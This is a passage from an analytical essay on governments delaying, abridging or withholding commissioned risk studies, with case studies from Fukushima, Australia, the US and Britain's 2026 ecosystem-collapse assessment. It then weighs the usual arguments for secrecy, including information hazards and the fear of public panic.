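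People outside the commission knew about the update and asked for it, as Wellock points out, so it was never strictly a secret. The commission turned down anti-nuclear groups and then Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, but promised Gravel an entirely new revision. That revision was supposed to cost about $200,000 and occupy a few staff, but they were busy with licence applications and made no progress. It eventually grew into the 1975 study, which employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. The commission released the old update in 1973, when it opened its files in response to a Freedom of Information Act demand.

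The definition of suppression covers nearly finished work because an agency could otherwise escape the charge by leaving a report incomplete. The update emerged as drafts and working papers, so a defender of the commission could argue that there was no finished study to suppress. Under this definition, it is still a clear case of suppression, because the commission had the results, refused to give them to people who had good reason to want them, and relied on an objection that it had not applied to milder results.

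An unpublished draft doesn't always contain bad news, though. Yirka (2011) reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, had used the same act to obtain a draft that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been working on for six years. The draft predicted far fewer deaths from a meltdown than earlier studies had, because it estimated that much less radioactive caesium would escape. The commission was still working on the study, which it published in 2012, and had nothing to gain by hiding that finding.

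### Kondo's worst case for Fukushima

On 25 March 2011, two weeks after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Shunsuke Kondo completed a worst-case study that Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, had requested. Kondo chaired the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which helps set nuclear policy. The scenario began with another explosion that forced workers off the site, leaving nobody to cool the other reactors and the pools of spent fuel.

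The evacuation zone at the time had a radius of 20 km. The Japan Times (2012) reported that in Kondo's worst case, places up to 170 km away might have to be evacuated permanently. People as far as 250 km away, including those in central Tokyo, might need the state's help if they chose to leave. KTAR's *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario*, an Associated Press story, put the population of Tokyo and its suburbs at 35 million and said contaminated land might stay unsafe for several decades.

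Only a small group of senior officials saw the study. The news agency Kyodo, quoted by Common Dreams (2012), reported that they had discussed keeping its existence secret and had treated it as Kondo's personal document so they could deny that an official study existed. Kyodo's sources were anonymous, but its account is specific. If it is right, the officials passed off a study that the prime minister had ordered as one man's private view, which is the reverse of what the German employee did with the ministry letterhead.

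The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun outlined the study in December 2011. Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the disaster response, made its contents public on 6 January 2012, and The Japan Times obtained a copy from the Cabinet Office under Japan's information disclosure law. Later that month, *Japanese officials kept nuclear report on evacuations secret* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reported that the government was still refusing to release the study. This seems to conflict with the Cabinet Office having already provided a copy. Perhaps officials would provide the study in response to a formal request but would not publish it.

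Officials said releasing the study would have caused a panic. Kondo had a better argument. According to the Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy*, he said the authorities would have had as much as a week or two to widen the evacuation zone if the worst had started to happen. If people can safely wait for a warning, they lose less by not knowing about the danger in advance. But moving millions of people in two weeks takes preparation, and the secrecy kept the local governments that would have had to receive them from preparing.

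Kondo also told The Japan Times (2012) that the scenario was "total fiction", that it overstated the contamination, and that steps had been taken to keep the crisis from going so far. He may well be right, but these points concern how likely the worst case was. If anything, they are a reason to publish, since Kondo could have given the distances and explained why the worst case was unlikely.

The justification for secrecy was also temporary. In the last week of March 2011 the plant was out of control and a panicked rush from Tokyo could have killed people, so keeping the study closed was at least defensible. By December, when the government declared the reactors stable, there was no longer a panic to prevent. Withholding a study can therefore be proper at first and later become suppression without anyone making a new decision.

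It is difficult to establish who made the original decision and why. Quintana notes that a crisis task force chaired by the prime minister kept no records of its meetings. Without minutes, neither critics nor officials can prove what the motive was.

### Australia's two climate assessments

Before the 2022 election, a group of retired Australian defence leaders proposed that the country assess climate change as a security threat. The Labor Party adopted the idea, won the election, and ordered two studies: one by the Office of National Intelligence on threats from abroad, and the National Climate Risk Assessment on risks at home. Critics have accused the government of suppressing both, but the charge is much stronger for the intelligence study.

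The intelligence assessment reached the government in December 2022, according to the Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's *Climate Risk Assessment* (2025). The government classified it and has never published any version. During 2023 it also refused to say when the assessment was completed, although the date would have been of little use to an enemy. SBS's *Labor won't release climate report on national security threat* reported that the foreign minister, Penny Wong, had ruled out releasing even a redacted text.

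Attempts to obtain it have gone on for nearly three years:

- In August 2023 David Pocock, an independent senator, and David Shoebridge, a Green, asked the Senate to order the government to produce the report. The Latch reported that both major parties voted the motion down. Several independent members of the lower house also backed a declassified version, according to The Canberra Times.
- In December 2024 the government and the intelligence office briefed independent members of parliament on the contents.
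- In December 2025 the Senate committee recommended that the government table a declassified version within three months.
- In February 2026, after Britain had published its abridged assessment, the retired defence leaders asked again. Johnston (2026), in *Calls to end climate security secrecy as UK fesses up*, quoted Pocock, who had been briefed, as calling the contents "terrifying".
- On 26 May 2026 Energy News Bulletin reported another refusal.

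Only one of the committee's six full members, its Green chair, supported the recommendation. The two Labor senators and the three from the opposition Coalition rejected it in dissenting reports. Pocock, who took part without being a full member, wanted to go further, with a new assessment and a public version every year.

The government has defended withholding the report in two ways. In 2023 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that plenty of material on climate and security was already public. In 2025 the Labor senators said that no report of this kind by the intelligence office had ever been released, because of national security. These defences fit together awkwardly, because the public material can replace the report only if it contains much the same information, and in that case a declassified version would reveal little. The most charitable reading is that the report adds frank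 judgements about neighbouring governments, which would be embarrassing to publish. That would justify cutting those passages, but probably not withholding the whole report.

The appeal to precedent is also weaker than it sounds. A letter in a file released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet mentions a 1981 climate report by the intelligence office's predecessor that has since been declassified. This doesn't refute the senators, because a government can release a decades-old report far more easily than a recent one, but it does show that intelligence reports on climate can be declassified.

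Campaigners at Climate Code Red (2025) think the government withheld the report because its findings would make Labor's support for new coal and gas projects look absurd. No published document shows this, and the government did publish the domestic assessment, which projected that rising seas would put 1.5 million Australians at risk by 2050. Laurie Laybourn, a researcher on climate risk, also told the Environmental Audit Committee that some of the intelligence material had since appeared in another assessment. On this evidence, the government has certainly withheld the report and has a plausible reason for keeping parts of it closed, but it has given no good reason for withholding all of it.

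The domestic assessment is a possible case of suppression by delay. The climate department had said on its website that the assessment would be published by the end of 2024, but it did not appear until 15 September 2025. A conservation campaigner told the Senate committee that the government seemed to have held it back so that it could approve an extension to the North West Shelf gas project. The Coalition senators said that Labor had withheld it until after the election of May 2025.

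Vicki Manson, whose agency, the Australian Climate Service, wrote the assessment, gave this account of the months before its release. In December 2024 the authors had only a working draft, and they spent the next three months trying to fill its gaps. In March 2025 they sent a draft to the departments and received more than 3,000 comments. From July to early September they checked the quality and presentation but added no new evidence. The minister received the final version on 5 September and published it ten days later. The work had taken a little over two years, compared with three to five for similar studies abroad.

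This looks mostly like slow clearance. A draft existed in December, as critics say, but its authors thought it unfit for decision-makers. The last two months are harder to judge, because the findings were presumably settled by then, and the government gave the gas project its final approval three days before the assessment came out. Pocock credits the release to pressure from the Senate, which had set up its inquiry on 26 August and was to hold a hearing on 16 September. The timing is consistent with his account, with the critics' account, and with the agency having finished when it said it did. If a comparison of the December draft with the published text showed that the main findings had hardly changed, the case for deliberate delay would be much stronger.

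### Rejected as bad work: Global Trends

Since 1997 the US National Intelligence Council had published *Global Trends*, an unclassified report on the next two decades or so, about every four years under administrations of both parties. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, decided not to issue the next edition and closed the group that wrote it. Her office said the draft violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities.

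The complaint about standards could justify the decision by itself. American intelligence agencies have written standards for analysis, covering matters like sources, uncertainty and alternative explanations, and a director should send back a draft that ignores them. The complaint about the president's priorities is harder to defend, because analysts are supposed to report what they think is coming, whoever is in office. A study of the next twenty years that matched the current president's priorities exactly would be suspicious. Gabbard's office gave both reasons together, which made the complaint about standards less believable.

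It also gave no examples of the errors, so outsiders couldn't judge them. Flawed drafts are usually corrected, and closing the group made that less likely. None of this proves that the draft was good. Gabbard could have supported her case by publishing the draft with her staff's criticisms. Without that, the decision certainly counts as withholding the draft and probably counts as suppressing it, though suppression is unproven.

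### Nobody has a count

In 2016 Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge, examined delays in publishing government research in Britain for the charity Sense about Science. The government was spending about £2.5 billion a year on research to inform policy, and Sedley found that only four of 24 departments kept a database of the research they had commissioned. He also looked at studies that had come out late when their findings were politically awkward, including one on food banks. He recommended a public register of commissioned research and a firm commitment to prompt publication.

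The missing databases are the more important finding. If a department doesn't know which studies it ordered, some will disappear without anyone deciding to hide them. Outsiders can't tell these from studies that someone hid deliberately, and nobody can work out what share of studies governments suppress.

Known cases of suppression can't show how common it is, even if they resemble one another, because we hear of a withheld study only if it gets out. Writers on the subject still often suggest that it is common. Hudson (2026), in *A UK Climate Security Report Backed by the Intelligence Services*, called the quiet release of Britain's ecosystem assessment part of a pattern seen many times before.

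Suppose that a government ordered 2,000 studies over some period and that ten of those it withheld later became public. If half of all withheld studies eventually get out, it withheld 20, or 1% of the total. If only one in a hundred gets out, it withheld 1,000, or half of the total. The ten known cases look exactly the same either way. (In reality we usually don't know the 2,000 either, since a study published on time makes no headlines for being published.)

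The known cases are a biased sample. Reporters will work much harder to obtain a plan for evacuating Tokyo than a study of moderate flooding, even if officials hid both for equally bad reasons, so the known cases probably make withheld studies seem more frightening than they are. The cases also come mostly from countries with laws that require governments to release documents. The files on the American reactor update and The Japan Times's copy of Kondo's study both came out through such laws. A country may have no known cases because its government is unusually open or because it is unusually secretive.

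A register like the one Sedley proposed would solve much of this if departments entered each study when they ordered it, before anyone knew the result, and later added the dates of delivery and release. Medical researchers likewise register clinical trials in advance so that others can notice when an unwelcome result is not published. Classified studies would need a different system, because even their titles may be sensitive. An auditor with the right clearances could count them and publish the number that had been withheld for more than, say, five years.

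## Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse, 2025–2026

MPs spent much of 2026 asking ministers and officials who ordered the government's assessment of ecosystem collapse, when its authors finished it and how many versions they wrote. Ministers and officials answered few of these questions. MPs could have looked up the answers if Britain had kept the kind of register that Sedley proposed. Part of the history comes from official statements and part only from journalists' unnamed sources.

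### A cancelled launch and a quiet release

The government planned to launch the assessment in October 2025 at the Natural History Museum in London, with King Charles present, but withdrew it at the last minute at Downing Street's behest, according to *UK has 'no future' if it fails to act on ecosystem collapse*, a Guardian report (Harvey, 2026). Ministers at the environment and energy departments then tried to release it at COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil that November, but failed. Anonymous insiders blamed the second failure on Morgan McSweeney, then an adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer.

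Ruth Chambers, a senior fellow at the think tank Green Alliance, had read that the government was suppressing the assessment and requested it under freedom of information rules. The government refused on grounds of national security, and Chambers asked for an internal review. On 20 January 2026, the deadline for that review, the government replied that it had published the information, as Chambers recounts in Green Alliance's *The national security assessment on ecosystem collapse is a government wake-up call* (2026). It had not alerted journalists. Chambers, who had not expected to succeed, thinks her request helped officials who favoured publication to win an internal argument. Publishing on the deadline also spared the government from having to defend its original refusal.

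Andrea Ledward, a director at the environment department, Defra, confirmed one part of this story in July, telling the Environmental Audit Committee that the precise timing of the release was "directly linked" to the request.

The published document was 14 pages long and marked "UK OFFICIAL", the lowest of Britain's three security classifications. It is still unclear who wrote it. According to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*, Defra led the work and drew on the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which includes the heads of the intelligence agencies. The Cabinet Office told MPs it was a Defra publication, but Mary Creagh, the nature minister at Defra, told them it belonged to no single department and that she had not commissioned it. Creagh believed it predated the Labour government, which took office in July 2024. However, it cites a source from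 2025, so work on it continued under Labour.

### The seven judgements

The web version, the UK Government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026), opens with seven key judgements. The percentages below come from the probability yardstick, the scale British intelligence analysts use.

| Judgement | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem loss threatens British security, and without major intervention the trend will continue to 2050 and beyond | Highly likely (80–90%) | High |
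| The knock-on risks include instability, conflict, migration and competition for resources | Likely (55–75%) | Moderate |
| Severe damage to the critical ecosystems would cut water supplies, harvests and fish stocks | Highly likely (80–90%), if the damage occurs | High |
| Every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse | None given | High |
| Some ecosystems, such as South East Asian coral reefs and boreal forests, start to collapse from 2030, and rainforests and mangroves from 2050 | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Low |
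| Some countries will face the risks sooner and act to secure their own food and water | Likely (55–75%) | Moderate |
| Britain could maintain its food security if ecosystem collapse drives countries to compete for food, unless it first makes its food system much more resilient | Unlikely (25–35%) | Moderate |

The assessment's most quoted judgement, that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse, is weaker than it sounds because it gives no date or probability. An ecosystem can be on such a pathway for centuries, or leave it if people stop the damage, and the main text adds the condition that current rates of loss continue. In their note on confidence, the analysts say they are highly confident that every critical ecosystem is degrading but have low confidence in the timing and route of any collapse.

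The assessment calls six regions "critical" because each has at least three of five worrying features. The analysts took a list of such features from the scientific literature and asked 81 biodiversity experts, in five workshops, to add to it and vote for the five that would most affect Britain. Scale of impact came first with 70 votes, and speed of collapse came third with 35. Since two of the five features concern how widely or how fast an ecosystem could collapse, the method favours ecosystems prone to collapse, and it is not very surprising that the assessment found all six heading that way. The method is a sensible way to choose what to worry about, but the finding does not extend to other ecosystems.

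The analysts think the Amazon, for example, is likely to turn into a drier savannah if people clear 20–25% of it while temperatures rise and fires spread. People have cleared 17% so far. The analysts warn that the true threshold could be higher or lower than scientists have found.

### Near-even odds inside a worst case

The analysts state that they assessed a reasonable worst case, a phrase planners normally use for something severe and fairly improbable. But they also call it a "realistic possibility" that some ecosystems will start collapsing from 2030, which, read plainly, means that this is almost as likely as not. If so, their scenario is close to their central expectation, and a real worst case would be much worse.

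The 45% chance of collapse may apply only if the worst-case assumptions come true. The only assumption the analysts clearly state is that present trends continue, which they consider highly likely without major intervention. Allowing for that would lower the figure only to between 32% and 45%. If the worst-case assumptions instead had a one in five chance of coming true, a 45% chance of collapse within them would add only 9 percentage points to the overall probability.

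"Worst case" makes more sense if it applies to the whole chain of events, from dying reefs to hunger and war, because a very unlikely chain can begin with a fairly likely event. The analysts probably meant this, but they don't explain it, so a reader who knows both terms will reasonably wonder whether one of them is a mistake.

Creagh told the Commons in June that the assessment "does not make predictions or set policy", according to Hansard's *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse* (2026). The assessment does not set policy, but its near-even odds on an event "from 2030" are hard to square with the claim that it makes no predictions. The prediction is a poor one, though, because it has no end date, so nobody could say the analysts had been wrong even if the boreal forests were still healthy in 2040.

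The wording also makes it easy to miss that collapse would only begin around 2030. The analysts expect the change to take about 10 years for coral reefs, 40 to 100 years for boreal forests, and 50 to 1,000 years for the Himalayas. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, misses this distinction. It describes some of the critical thresholds as "estimated to arrive as soon as 2030", which presents a low-confidence judgement of less than even odds as an expected date.

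The assessment is inconsistent about confidence and timing. Its summary gives low confidence for the whole judgement on timing, but a later table rates confidence for the coral reefs as "medium", which is not one of the assessment's three ratings. Elsewhere, "from 2030" becomes "by 2030 or sooner". These look like editing errors, but they matter because the document depends on the exact meaning of such words.

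Sammy Wilson, a Democratic Unionist MP on the Environmental Audit Committee, took the low confidence as a reason to doubt the assessment. He recalled *The Population Bomb*, a 1960s book that wrongly forecast mass starvation in Britain and America, and asked how this assessment differed. Laurie Laybourn, the climate-risk researcher, replied that professional threat assessors had written this one and that the damage to nature had become much worse since the book. His second point is stronger, since professionals also get things wrong. Low confidence does not mean that the danger is small, and Sarah Redicker, an environmental social scientist at the University of Exeter, pointed out that by the time observers can be sure an ecosystem has passed a threshold, it is too late to protect it.

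According to the assessment, Britain is unlikely to maintain its food security if ecosystem collapse drives countries to compete for food, which means it would have a 65–75% chance of failing. The published text gives no probability for that competition, which readers would need to work out the overall chance that Britain runs short of food. The closest judgement is on competition for resources, which also covers water and minerals.

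### What the longer text is said to contain

Two news organisations have reported on a longer version. The Times described it in January, and Murray's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* summarised that story. ITV News, whose reporters had seen extracts, published *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash* (2026) in February. Everything in the third column below is based only on press reports.

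| Subject | Published text | Longer text, according to the press | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Damage, with no estimate of the future loss | GDP 12% lower by 2030 than it would otherwise have been | ITV News |
| Food | Britain unlikely to stay food-secure if countries compete for food | A realistic possibility of global competition for food by the 2030s | The Times |
| Himalayas | Risk of water shortages | Tension "almost certainly" rising between China, India and Pakistan, with a threat of nuclear war | Both |
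| Disease | New diseases | Anthrax, and possible "mass mortality" in worst cases | ITV News |
| Migration | Millions displaced | More polarised politics in Britain and pressure on its infrastructure | Both |
| War | Conflict within and between states more likely | NATO drawn into conflicts over farmland | Both |
| Terrorism | More opportunities for terrorist groups | A surge in eco-terrorism | The Times |

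The existence of a longer text is better established than its contents. Toby Perkins, who chairs the committee, told the July hearing that many of its members had already seen a leaked copy, and Creagh declined to discuss "the different versions". The two news organisations quote very similar passages on the Himalayas and on British politics, so they had probably seen the same document and may have had the same source. Extracts can omit conditions stated in the surrounding text, and three of these need careful reading.

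In the Himalayan passage, "almost certainly" applies to rising tension if the rivers shrink. Neither account gives a probability for nuclear war, which would be several steps beyond rising tension.

The GDP figure fits badly with the published judgements because it would require enormous damage by 2030, the earliest year the summary gives for any ecosystem to start collapsing. The analysts may have taken the figure from an extreme scenario or included costs from degradation already under way, but ITV's extract doesn't show which.

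The passage on food could be the most important omission, because it comes close to supplying the missing number. If global competition for food by the 2030s is a realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%), and Britain would then have a 65–75% chance of failing to stay food-secure, multiplying the two gives a chance of about 26% to 37% that Britain fails, provided it does little to strengthen its food system first. This estimate is rough because The Times's extract concerns the effects of climate change and not only ecosystem collapse. Making it requires the longer text, which a minister might have but a farmer would not.

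Nobody has established which version the government meant to launch in October. Monbiot (2026), in *30 x Never*, a Guardian column, supposed that the people in Downing Street who stopped the launch also cut the text. But Ledward told MPs that officials had written the 14 pages for the public, which suggests otherwise. In the published text, a passage on the planet's environmental limits uses figures from 2023, with a note that newer research came out after drafting. The newer research is presumably the September 2025 update, since the text cites one source from that year. So at least this passage existed before the planned launch, and the short version may have too. Chambers has asked the government whether the published text is the one that existed when she first requested it.

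### Reasons given and reasons reported

| Decision | Reason the government gave | Reason reported from insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the October launch | None when MPs asked Creagh in July about resistance to publication | The findings were "too negative" and would draw attention to the government's failure to act |
| Refusing Chambers's request | National security | None |
| Keeping the longer text closed | The published findings are stark enough, and ministers do not discuss versions of such assessments | The government's nature policies do not match the severity of the conclusions |

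Murray adds that people in Downing Street reportedly disliked the warnings that tropical deforestation could raise British food prices. Chambers suggests that the passages on migration may have been awkward.

The insiders' explanations are plausible and consistent with one another. However, they may come from a few people who lost the argument and had good reason to describe the winners unkindly. A record of the discussions would help, but Pashby reported in *UK government accused of concealing report on climate and biodiversity emergencies* that the Cabinet Office had refused a request for officials' exchanges about the timing.

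### Was the short version enough?

The Environmental Audit Committee put this question to four witnesses on 18 May 2026. Lieutenant General Richard Nugee thought the published text was so stark that the missing detail might not matter much, and compared it with the short version of his own Ministry of Defence report. He could vouch for that summary because he had written the full report, but he could only suppose that the published ecosystem assessment was as reliable.

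Redicker agreed with much of this but wanted the full report, especially the scientific evidence for its strongest claims about impacts and timing. The published text states, for example, that a 1% rise in food insecurity compels 1.9% more people to migrate. Redicker traced this figure to a World Food Programme study of people fleeing conflict, which can't support a general rule about nature loss and migration. The endnote cites a 2021 report by an American think tank, so a reader has to go through two documents to find the problem. Redicker called the suggestion that biodiversity loss would cause mass migration to Britain "just plainly wrong".

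Nugee was asking whether ministers know enough to act, and Redicker whether anyone else can check what they know, so both can be right. Ministers can start making the food supply more resilient without relying on a disputed migration statistic, but an official designing a border policy might rely on it. Redicker also warned that treating nature loss as a security threat tends to lead governments towards border control. Her criticism was possible only because the government had published some of its evidence.

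The other two witnesses leaned towards publication. Laybourn said whole sectors of society now need quite detailed information about such threats, and that each delay in admitting a threat makes the next admission harder. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London said outsiders can't judge whether the government's response matches the threat without knowing how closely the two versions agree. Carla Denyer, a Green MP, listed local councils, the devolved governments and disaster responders among those who might need the detail to do their jobs.

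### The committee's request

Denyer also told the May session that the committee had asked to read the full text in confidence and that the government was still considering the request. By 8 July officials had refused, and the Cabinet Office declined to send anyone to that day's hearing. Perkins complained that The Times and ITV could see a document that his committee could not. Creagh replied that she would discuss only the published document.

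The hearing also spent some time on a different document, a Defra "futures report" that apparently warned that Britain's food, water and ecosystems could be at risk of collapse by 2030. The Times dated it to 2024 and Creagh to 2022. Creagh said that Defra had never finished the report, checked its quality or adopted it as government analysis. She made no such criticism of the national security assessment, which she called groundbreaking. The Ministry of Defence is building the assessment into its strategic planning, according to Pollard (2026), in *National Security*. The British government has therefore accepted the published findings, unlike the German government, which never accepted those of its interior ministry's paper. The British government also has not justified withholding the longer text by calling it bad work.

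Six days after the hearing, Creagh (2026), in *Letter from the Under Secretary of State for Nature*, denied that the government had briefed the media on information withheld from the committee. The letter presented the January text as the government's full public position. In September, Williamson (2026), in *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse*, reported that the full text was still being withheld. By then, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. No release is on record as of early December 2026, although Burnham could publish the text and leave Starmer to explain the delay.

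### Delay, abridgement and refusal

The delay lasted about three months and meets the conditions for suppression. The study was far enough along for a launch with the king. Ledward tied the eventual date to the information request, so it is unlikely that the authors just needed more time. The government cited national security, yet it published the study on the day it would have had to defend that reason. None of this evidence depends on the insiders' account of what Downing Street wanted. The main doubt is whether officials spent those months cutting down a longer text, in which case some of the delay was editing. The delay probably did little practical harm, since the analysts place the danger years ahead, but delegates at COP30 did not have the findings.

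Newspapers found the text within days of its release without notice, so the release does not count as a separate case. Chandler thought the manner of release had reduced public attention, which is a fair complaint about publicity but doesn't show that anyone lost access.

The abridgement is harder to judge, because nobody has published both texts. Some of the reported cuts have an obvious justification: a British government might reasonably prefer not to publish its views on a war between three nuclear powers, or a passage, reported by ITV, on how hostile states could target the food system. Editors may also have removed claims they thought weak, possibly including the GDP figure. But the probability of competition for food would not help an enemy much, and it would help farmers and food companies decide how far to prepare. If The Times quoted it correctly and no better reason for the cut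 emerges, leaving it out was suppression. For the other cuts, the evidence supports only the word "abridged."

The refusal to the committee is the hardest to defend. MPs who examine the government's environmental record have a strong claim to the evidence behind it, and they offered to read it in confidence, which would have met most objections about enemies and allies. Creagh answered that the published findings are stark enough. That might explain why MPs could manage without the longer text, but it doesn't show that letting them read it would do any harm. On the reasons given so far, this is suppression. Ministers could have made a better defence by arguing that intelligence material belongs with the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members routinely read secret documents, and offering that committee the full text, but Creagh made no such offer at the July hearing.

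## The arguments for and against keeping a study secret

Officials who keep a study secret usually give one or more of five reasons: authors would write less frankly if they expected publication, an enemy could use the details, the public would panic, a foreign government would take offence, or readers would mistake a worst case for a prediction. All five are claims about the effects of publication, so evidence can count for or against them. Each may apply to only some pages of a study.

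### Frank advice

An official who expects newspapers to quote a draft will be tempted to cut the sentence most likely to cause trouble, which may be the one the minister most needs to read. If the government publishes one study, officials will write later ones more blandly, and ministers will work from worse advice for years.

There is some evidence that people speak less freely when their words will be published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) cites research on the committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of the debate seemed to fall. The transcripts come out only after about five years, so even a distant prospect of publication may inhibit people. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later analysed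 the same transcripts and found that newer members did conform more, but also came better prepared. They thought the better preparation probably mattered more.

However, a transcript names the speaker of each remark, while a study by civil servants or intelligence analysts usually appears without its authors' names. The American evidence is therefore a reason to keep drafts, minutes and names secret, but a weak reason to withhold the final text. Authors also have more reason to check their endnotes if they know specialists will read them.

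Confidentiality protects analysts who fear newspapers or the opposition, but not those who fear whoever commissioned the study. Tulsi Gabbard, for example, closed the group that wrote *Global Trends* over a draft the public had never seen.

### What an enemy could use

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, because a capable team that learns something is possible may work out the rest. Even public facts may become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because this can show an attacker which of many options are worth pursuing.

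The case for secrecy is strong if an enemy lacks the information, could get it from the study, and could do more harm with it than other readers could prevent. A hostile state could use a list of the ports whose loss would leave Britain hungry, whereas nobody could use a study of drought to cause one. Officials can often withhold the list and still publish the finding that Britain depends on a few ports. The same distinction applies to tests of AI models, whose public reviews the US government has halted. A model's score for breaking into networks is a general finding, while the method of the break-in is operational detail.

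A report can help an attacker even if it contains no technical detail. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. A report that ranked forty possible attacks by the damage they would do, for example, might save an attacker months of work. It is even harder to decide whether to disclose gaps in emergency stocks. If hospitals have too little of an antidote, the people who could buy more need to know, but the same information would help someone choose a poison.

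Suppose there is a 1% chance, over ten years, of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which is an expected toll of 100. Suppose also that publishing a study of such attacks would let hospitals prepare and save a fifth of the victims, so the attack would kill 8,000. Publication would then save lives on average unless it raised the chance of an attack above 1.25%, at which point the expected toll would again be 100. Nobody can measure so small a change, but officials can ask whether a given page could plausibly make an attack a quarter more likely. A page of laboratory methods might, but an estimate of deaths almost certainly would not.

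Secrecy can also attract the attention it is meant to prevent. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who learns that officials are hiding an idea may conclude that it is a good one. This is a reason to be discreet about dangerous details and to avoid classifying ordinary ones.

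### The fear of panic

Japanese officials said that releasing Shunsuke Kondo's worst case for Fukushima would have caused a panic. Their argument assumes that people who learned of the danger would have acted recklessly, that this would have done more harm than ignorance, and that secrecy could prevent the panic. Sociologists have studied the first assumption for decades, and most think it is wrong.

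In *Panic* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke distinguishes fear, which is common in disasters, from reckless behaviour that harms oneself or others, which is rare. E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything that could be called panic.

One of Clarke's cases is a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people in 1977. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff told them to leave. Most lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them or drag them out of the way. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner, which is the opposite of the usual worry that shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre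 will cause a deadly panic.

Later reviews broadly agree. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) found consistent evidence that survivors help one another, although about 15% of people freeze and some evacuations are uncoordinated. It also reports that people become more anxious and distressed when they think the authorities are not telling them enough. Withholding information may even produce the disorder that officials fear. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reports that people in small incidents have sometimes refused decontamination when nobody had properly explained why they needed it.

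Officials often expect the public to panic, even if it rarely does. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew on several examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and called the argument "evocative, not definitive". Researchers now often use "elite panic" for the first of these relationships, in which officials' fear that the public will panic leads them to hide information or impose control.

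Clarke gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, when the utility's representatives, trying to "ease the level of panic and concern", failed to tell residents, and even government officials, how serious the situation was. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) gives another example, from Fukushima. The Japanese government delayed forecasts of where the radiation would spread, saying they could provoke panic, and apologised in May 2011. That decision is harder to excuse than the secrecy over Kondo's study, because the forecasts described a leak that had happened and residents needed that information to decide which way to flee.

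The research has limits. Clarke concedes that panic can't be statistically proven rare without a full survey of disasters. Of the 21 sources that Alkalai Tavori and colleagues reviewed, 13 were conceptual papers, and only one compared the choices of emergency workers and others who believed such myths with the choices of people who did not. Their review also left out politicians, senior officials not directly involved in emergency response, and research that dealt only with preparedness. It therefore covers police officers and fire chiefs at the scene, and offers little evidence about a minister deciding whether to publish a report years before any disaster.

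Unlike the people in the Cabaret Room, the readers of such a report are safe for now, have plenty of time, and may not believe it. The best evidence of how they react may be the response to Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse, which warned of failing food supplies. Four months after its release, Toby Perkins, the chair of the Environmental Audit Committee, complained that the public was barely aware of it. One case doesn't prove much, but readers of most scenario studies seem to me more likely to be indifferent than to panic.

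People can also do harm without panicking. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That was a few thousand people, but roughly 144,000 left. Their departure was fairly orderly and their reasons were understandable, but an evacuation on that scale can block the roads for those in most danger. In Tokyo in March 2011, several million people calmly leaving by car was probably a greater danger than a stampede. Officials who fear blocked roads should say so and prepare a traffic plan, which would be difficult to do in secret.

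The panic argument is strongest for financial markets, because fear can cause the event people fear. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Econlib (2008) asked, during that October's market panic, whether it would have happened if American leaders had not spoken so gloomily in public in the preceding weeks. That was conjecture, and the banks had real losses. Still, if a study names a bank that is likely to fail, the government has a good reason to keep the name secret until it has arranged a rescue.

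Some research uses "panic" more freely. *The manifestation and causes of public panic* describes a growing sense of panic in China early in the Covid-19 outbreak, some of it directed at people from Wuhan who might carry the virus. It also reports that accurate information about the virus was slow to come out. Fear of strangers is harmful even if it doesn't cause a stampede, but this example supports releasing information at least as strongly as it supports withholding it.

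### Offended governments and misread worst cases

A study of war, migration or shared rivers has to discuss other countries, and their governments may resent it. They probably already know that foreign analysts write such things, but public acknowledgement can still do damage. A foreign minister who would ignore a rumour about a British report may have to protest once the report is on a government website. Bostrom calls this a recognition hazard. His example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know what happened, and each may know that the other knows, but they can avoid embarrassment as long as neither has to admit it.

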